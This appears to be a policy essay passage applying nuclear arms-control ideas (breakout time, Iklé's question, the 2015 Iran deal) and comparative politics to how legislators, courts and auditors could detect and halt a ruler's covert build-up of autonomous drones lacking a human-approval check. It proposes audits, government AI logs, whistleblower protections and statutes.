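Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have defended a plant against its host country. The plan would therefore have spread the plants among countries, so that a government tempted to seize those on its territory would know that others could seize theirs.

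In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1962), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmed countries could still rearm, so their safety would depend on how much a head start was worth. If a lead of a few weeks could decide a war, every crisis might start a race to rebuild. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he wrote that the useful question is how many nuclear weapons a government could produce, and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, whereas India might now need a few weeks or less. He expected a disarmed world to be nervous, with countries keeping plans to rebuild quickly and to attack one another's nuclear facilities first.

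The writer Jonathan Schell was more hopeful. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that countries give up their weapons but stay ready to rebuild them. In the phrase that Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory", because any country that cheated would soon face equally armed rivals.

Schell's scheme does not work inside one country, because the ruler's opponents have no factory to build a force of their own. If provincial governors could build a rival drone force in 12 months, they might deter an 18-month rebuild, but the country would be preparing for civil war. Instead, courts have to respond with orders, legislators with budgets, and officials with refusals. They also have to stay ready through years in which nothing happens, and Ford warns that even a well-funded rebuilding programme tends to decay.

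### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961) that detecting a violation achieves nothing by itself. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his warning that a country will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had made the argument a year earlier in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

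Iklé distinguished between responses that restore the earlier situation and responses that punish. If the injured country only restores the balance, the cheat loses nothing by trying, a position he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A ruler is in that position if a court only cancels his weapons contract. In the earlier example, a ruler who would lose his office if discovered should start only if the chance of being stopped is below one in three. If he would lose only the contract, a loss of 5 against a gain of 50, he should start as long as that chance is below about 91 per cent.

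However, punishment also burdens those who impose it. Iklé thought a country could deter cheating only if it was visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Legislators who cut off money for drones during a foreign crisis would also take a risk, since voters might blame them for weakening the country.

They would also need evidence the public trusted. Iklé expected sanctions to be hard to sustain, and he thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly. Roberts adds that the United States has often failed to convince even its allies. After it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, it could not persuade critics that the factory had been making weapons. He suspects that some governments find it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. A ruler's allies in a legislature would also be tempted to argue rather than act.

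### The one-year breakout time in the 2015 Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of at least a year for the first ten years, so that governments could detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond. Before the deal, it had estimated the breakout time at two to three months.

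The year covered only the time needed to enrich uranium for one bomb, not to build the bomb. Enrichment takes a known amount of effort, which engineers measure in separative work units. Let W be the effort needed for one bomb, S the effort already stored in partly enriched uranium, n the number of centrifuges and e the effort each supplies in a year. Then, roughly,

breakout time = (W − S) / (n × e)

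Making about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes some 5,400 units of enrichment work. The deal allowed Iran a small stock of low-enriched uranium, which would have saved about 940 of those units and left about 4,460. It also left Iran 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, each supplying about 0.9 units a year, for a total of about 4,554 a year. At that rate, Iran would have needed just under a year. Official models were more detailed and allowed for Iran reinstalling machines from storage, but they used the same main quantities. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium.

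President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. About 98 per cent of the enrichment work is already done at that level, so S had almost caught up with W. In early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium. The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes* gives about 42 kg as enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for ten.

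### What governments did with the warning

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. Work at those sites could therefore stay hidden only briefly. Governments watched Iran's breakout time shrink for six years. They imposed sanctions, passed resolutions and negotiated, but did not restore the lost time.

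They had even agreed on a response beforehand. Any country still in the deal could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously violating it. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. But a country had to complain first, and Britain, France and Germany waited until August 28, 2025, more than six years after the first breach and seven weeks before their power to do so expired. The sanctions returned a month later.

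The three governments had reasons to wait. They hoped to save the deal, Iran could still have reversed many of its steps, and the United States had abandoned its own obligations first. When the United States tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that the United States had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, although neither presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The bombing damaged the plants and also ended governments' view of them. On June 12, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the bombing began that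 day and that no inspector has ever seen the plant.

A second war began on February 28, 2026. The IAEA then stopped its verification work in Iran under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

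It is still unclear whether the late response worked. Iran is not known to have a bomb, and the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign in October that Iran had tried to repair the bombed plants. But his inspectors cannot say where the 440.9 kg of uranium is. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. A government that expects to be bombed after an inspection report has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and a ruler would have a similar reason to get rid of auditors if an audit seemed likely to lead to a coup.

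### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Iran could shut the inspectors out, but it could not dismiss Grossi or replace the governments that received his reports. A ruler can often dismiss his own country's auditors and replace its judges, so domestic opponents need a response that still works after he has tried to do both.

Inspectors would also find an authorization check harder to measure than uranium. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned one missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how experts told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and argue that nothing comparable yet exists for AI. Two drones could look identical even if only one needs approval to fire. An inspector could count the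 drones that have the check if it is a piece of hardware, but if it is only software, there is little to count and the operator could change it soon after the inspection.

Domestic opponents also have some advantages over foreign governments. A judge can halt a contract and legislators can demand to enter their own country's factories, whereas a foreign government might have to bomb the factories to stop production or negotiate a treaty to inspect them.

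### Why opponents who see the signs may wait

A rebuild can proceed in steps that are each easy to excuse, such as an order for 200 unchecked drones for use abroad, then a waiver for a test, then a new base near the capital. Suppose legislators initially think a takeover is 5 per cent likely, and each of eight steps should add 5 points. By the end they should think it is 45 per cent likely, but they may never notice this if they only debate whether the latest step is alarming.

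Each group may also wait for the others to act. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a ruler who can abuse his power unless two groups of citizens resist together. A group that resists alone fails and ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. The ruler can therefore mistreat one group and reward the other for not resisting.

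The problem gets worse when success requires more groups. Suppose a group loses 10 by resisting, whether or not it succeeds, gains 30 from success, and success requires all five groups. Each should resist only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other four will. If each of the four is independently 80 per cent likely to join, the chance that all do is 41 per cent, so resisting is worthwhile. If each is 70 per cent likely, the chance falls to 24 per cent and no group resists, so a small loss of confidence is enough to stop a response that most people want.

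Weingast thought a constitution could help by stating clearly which acts citizens should resist, so that each group expects the others to recognise a violation. A law banning automated weapons that lack the check would give opponents a similar signal, though applying his argument to weapons is an inference. Without such a law, opponents first have to agree on whether anything is wrong.

### Gamboa's comparison of Colombia and Venezuela

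Opponents may also wait because attacking too early can strengthen the ruler. Laura Gamboa's *Resisting Backsliding* (2022) compares two popular presidents who tried to weaken the limits on their power, Álvaro Uribe of Colombia and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela. Uribe left office on schedule in 2010, while Chávez consolidated power. Gamboa attributes much of the difference to how their opponents fought them.

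Uribe's opponents mostly used Congress, elections and the courts. They could not outvote his coalition when it proposed a referendum on letting him run for a third term, but they slowed the bill and recorded irregularities in how Congress handled it. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck the referendum down, partly because of those irregularities. Uribe accepted the ruling, which came three months before the presidential election.

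Many of Chávez's opponents tried to remove him before his term ended. They backed a coup in April 2002 and an oil industry strike that began that December, and they boycotted the 2005 legislative election. Each time, they lost positions they still held. Chávez purged the officer corps after the coup and dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after the strike. The boycott gave his supporters every seat in the legislature. Gamboa argues that these tactics also damaged the opposition's democratic reputation and made it easier for Chávez to justify repression.

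One objection is that Colombia's court was stronger from the start, so peaceful methods had a better chance there. Opponents may also turn to coups because they have already lost the courts. But Venezuela's supreme court still defied Chávez in August 2002, when it refused to put four senior officers on trial over the coup. This supports Gamboa's claim that Chávez's opponents gave up on institutions too early, though a comparison of two countries cannot show how much the opponents' choices mattered.

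Her advice is harder to follow against a rebuild. Delay hurt Uribe in Colombia because he needed the referendum before a fixed election, but a weapons factory keeps working while lawyers argue about the contract. Construction of Trump's border wall also continued during litigation. In 2019 he used an emergency declaration and transfers of military money to build a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. A judge blocked some of the spending within months, but the Supreme Court let it continue during the appeal and never decided whether the transfers were lawful. A new president stopped construction in January 2021. Opponents who rely on courts therefore need an early order that stops the work until the final ruling.

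### What opponents could prepare, and who could cancel it

Measures taken before a rebuild can lead to earlier discovery, which shortens the hidden interval (H), or to a faster response, which shortens the response time (T). A ruler can cancel many of them, but if he has to do so publicly, the cancellation warns his opponents. For example, if he asks the legislature to repeal the check in month 1 of an 18-month rebuild, they have 17 months left. The weakest measures are those he can end quietly. The table uses American institutions, and its entries are inferences from the law and the cases below.

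| Measure | Shortens | Who could cancel it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and audits of weapons | H | The president or defence secretary, if the testers work for them. Auditors who work for Congress are safer. | Days |
| Logs of government AI use | H | The agency that runs the system | Minutes, though a gap would be visible if somebody outside held a copy |
| Protected disclosure to legislators | H and T | Congress could repeal the protection, and officials could punish a witness despite it. | Months to repeal, days to punish |
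| A statute requiring the check | T | Congress and the president together, or government lawyers who reinterpret it | Months to repeal, days to reinterpret |
| A response agreed in advance | T | Whoever has promised to carry it out | At once, if it depends on a fresh decision |

Laws do not always protect oversight within the executive branch. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office by law in 1983, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half with a memo in May 2025. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. Eight months later, a judge ruled that he had broken the law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate them. Trump could not have dismissed the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the same way, because the law leaves removal to Congress. Forethought proposes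 giving the GAO more capacity to audit military and intelligence AI.

An auditor who can only write reports may change nothing. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about military uses of AI research and calls for institutions to have a formal power to halt them. The paper assumes rather than shows that a veto would work, but the difference between reporting and blocking matters here because a tester who can block delivery shortens T as well as H.

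Forethought also wants the law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI companies often cannot monitor this use themselves, because government contracts commonly forbid them to keep the data. Logs would help most if a ruler used AI to design the new weapons, because few people would know of the work.

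But officials can avoid a logged system. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat where some messages were set to disappear. False alarms are another problem. If government systems handle a million tasks a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, a committee gets 100 false alarms a day. A halt in the logs would be easier to notice, provided a court held a copy and somebody checked it daily.

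Schelling thought that a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a refrigerator, and that only a whistleblower might reveal it. In November 2026, the State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, apparently for similar reasons. Within a country, a witness needs protection and a quick way to reach someone who can act.

A complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine shows how the official route to Congress can fail. An intelligence official submitted it on August 12, 2019. The law gave the inspector general 14 days to review it and the director of national intelligence 7 more to send it to Congress, but the acting director held it back after consulting the Justice Department. Congress received it on September 25, after 44 days instead of 21, and only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Trump dismissed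 the inspector general the following April. Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national security speak to Congress directly, which would bypass the officials who caused the delay.

A statute would be harder to remove than the present Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which also lets the deputy defence secretary waive most of its senior review when the military need is urgent. Forethought sees an opening for a statute in the defence bill that Congress has to pass every year. However, a president could reasonably object that an enemy who cut the approval channel might disable every drone subject to the check. Schelling similarly warned that storing nuclear warheads away from their missiles gives an enemy more points to attack. Limiting the check to domestic use would answer much of this objection.

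Even a clear statutory deadline can fail if the president's lawyers redefine its terms. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations in Libya past 60 days, arguing that they did not count as hostilities. A weapons statute would be harder to evade if payments to the factory stopped automatically unless an official outside the executive certified that each batch had the check. A ruler could still look for other money, as Trump did for the border wall, but he would need people to move it unlawfully.

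Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Opponents of a ruler could make similar plans. Parties could agree to hold a vote within a week of the first unchecked delivery, and supplier countries could agree to stop exporting motors and chips. Settling these steps beforehand would save the months a coalition might otherwise spend negotiating them.

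Governments in the Americas made an agreement of this kind in 1991. Under Resolution 1080 of the Organization of American States, foreign ministers would meet within ten days of a "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government. They used it over Peru in 1992 and Guatemala in 1993. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, promised new elections and stayed in power, while Guatemala's president fell largely because of opposition at home. The resolution got outsiders to meet quickly but did not specify what they would do, and a missing drone part would probably not have counted as an interruption.

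The trigger for responding to a rebuild would have to be something people can check, such as the delivery of a weapon without the approval hardware. If a foreign government promises to respond, the ruler can't cancel that promise, although the government itself still can. The Iran sanctions suggest that the response should go ahead by default, so that anyone who wants to wait has to persuade the others to stop it.
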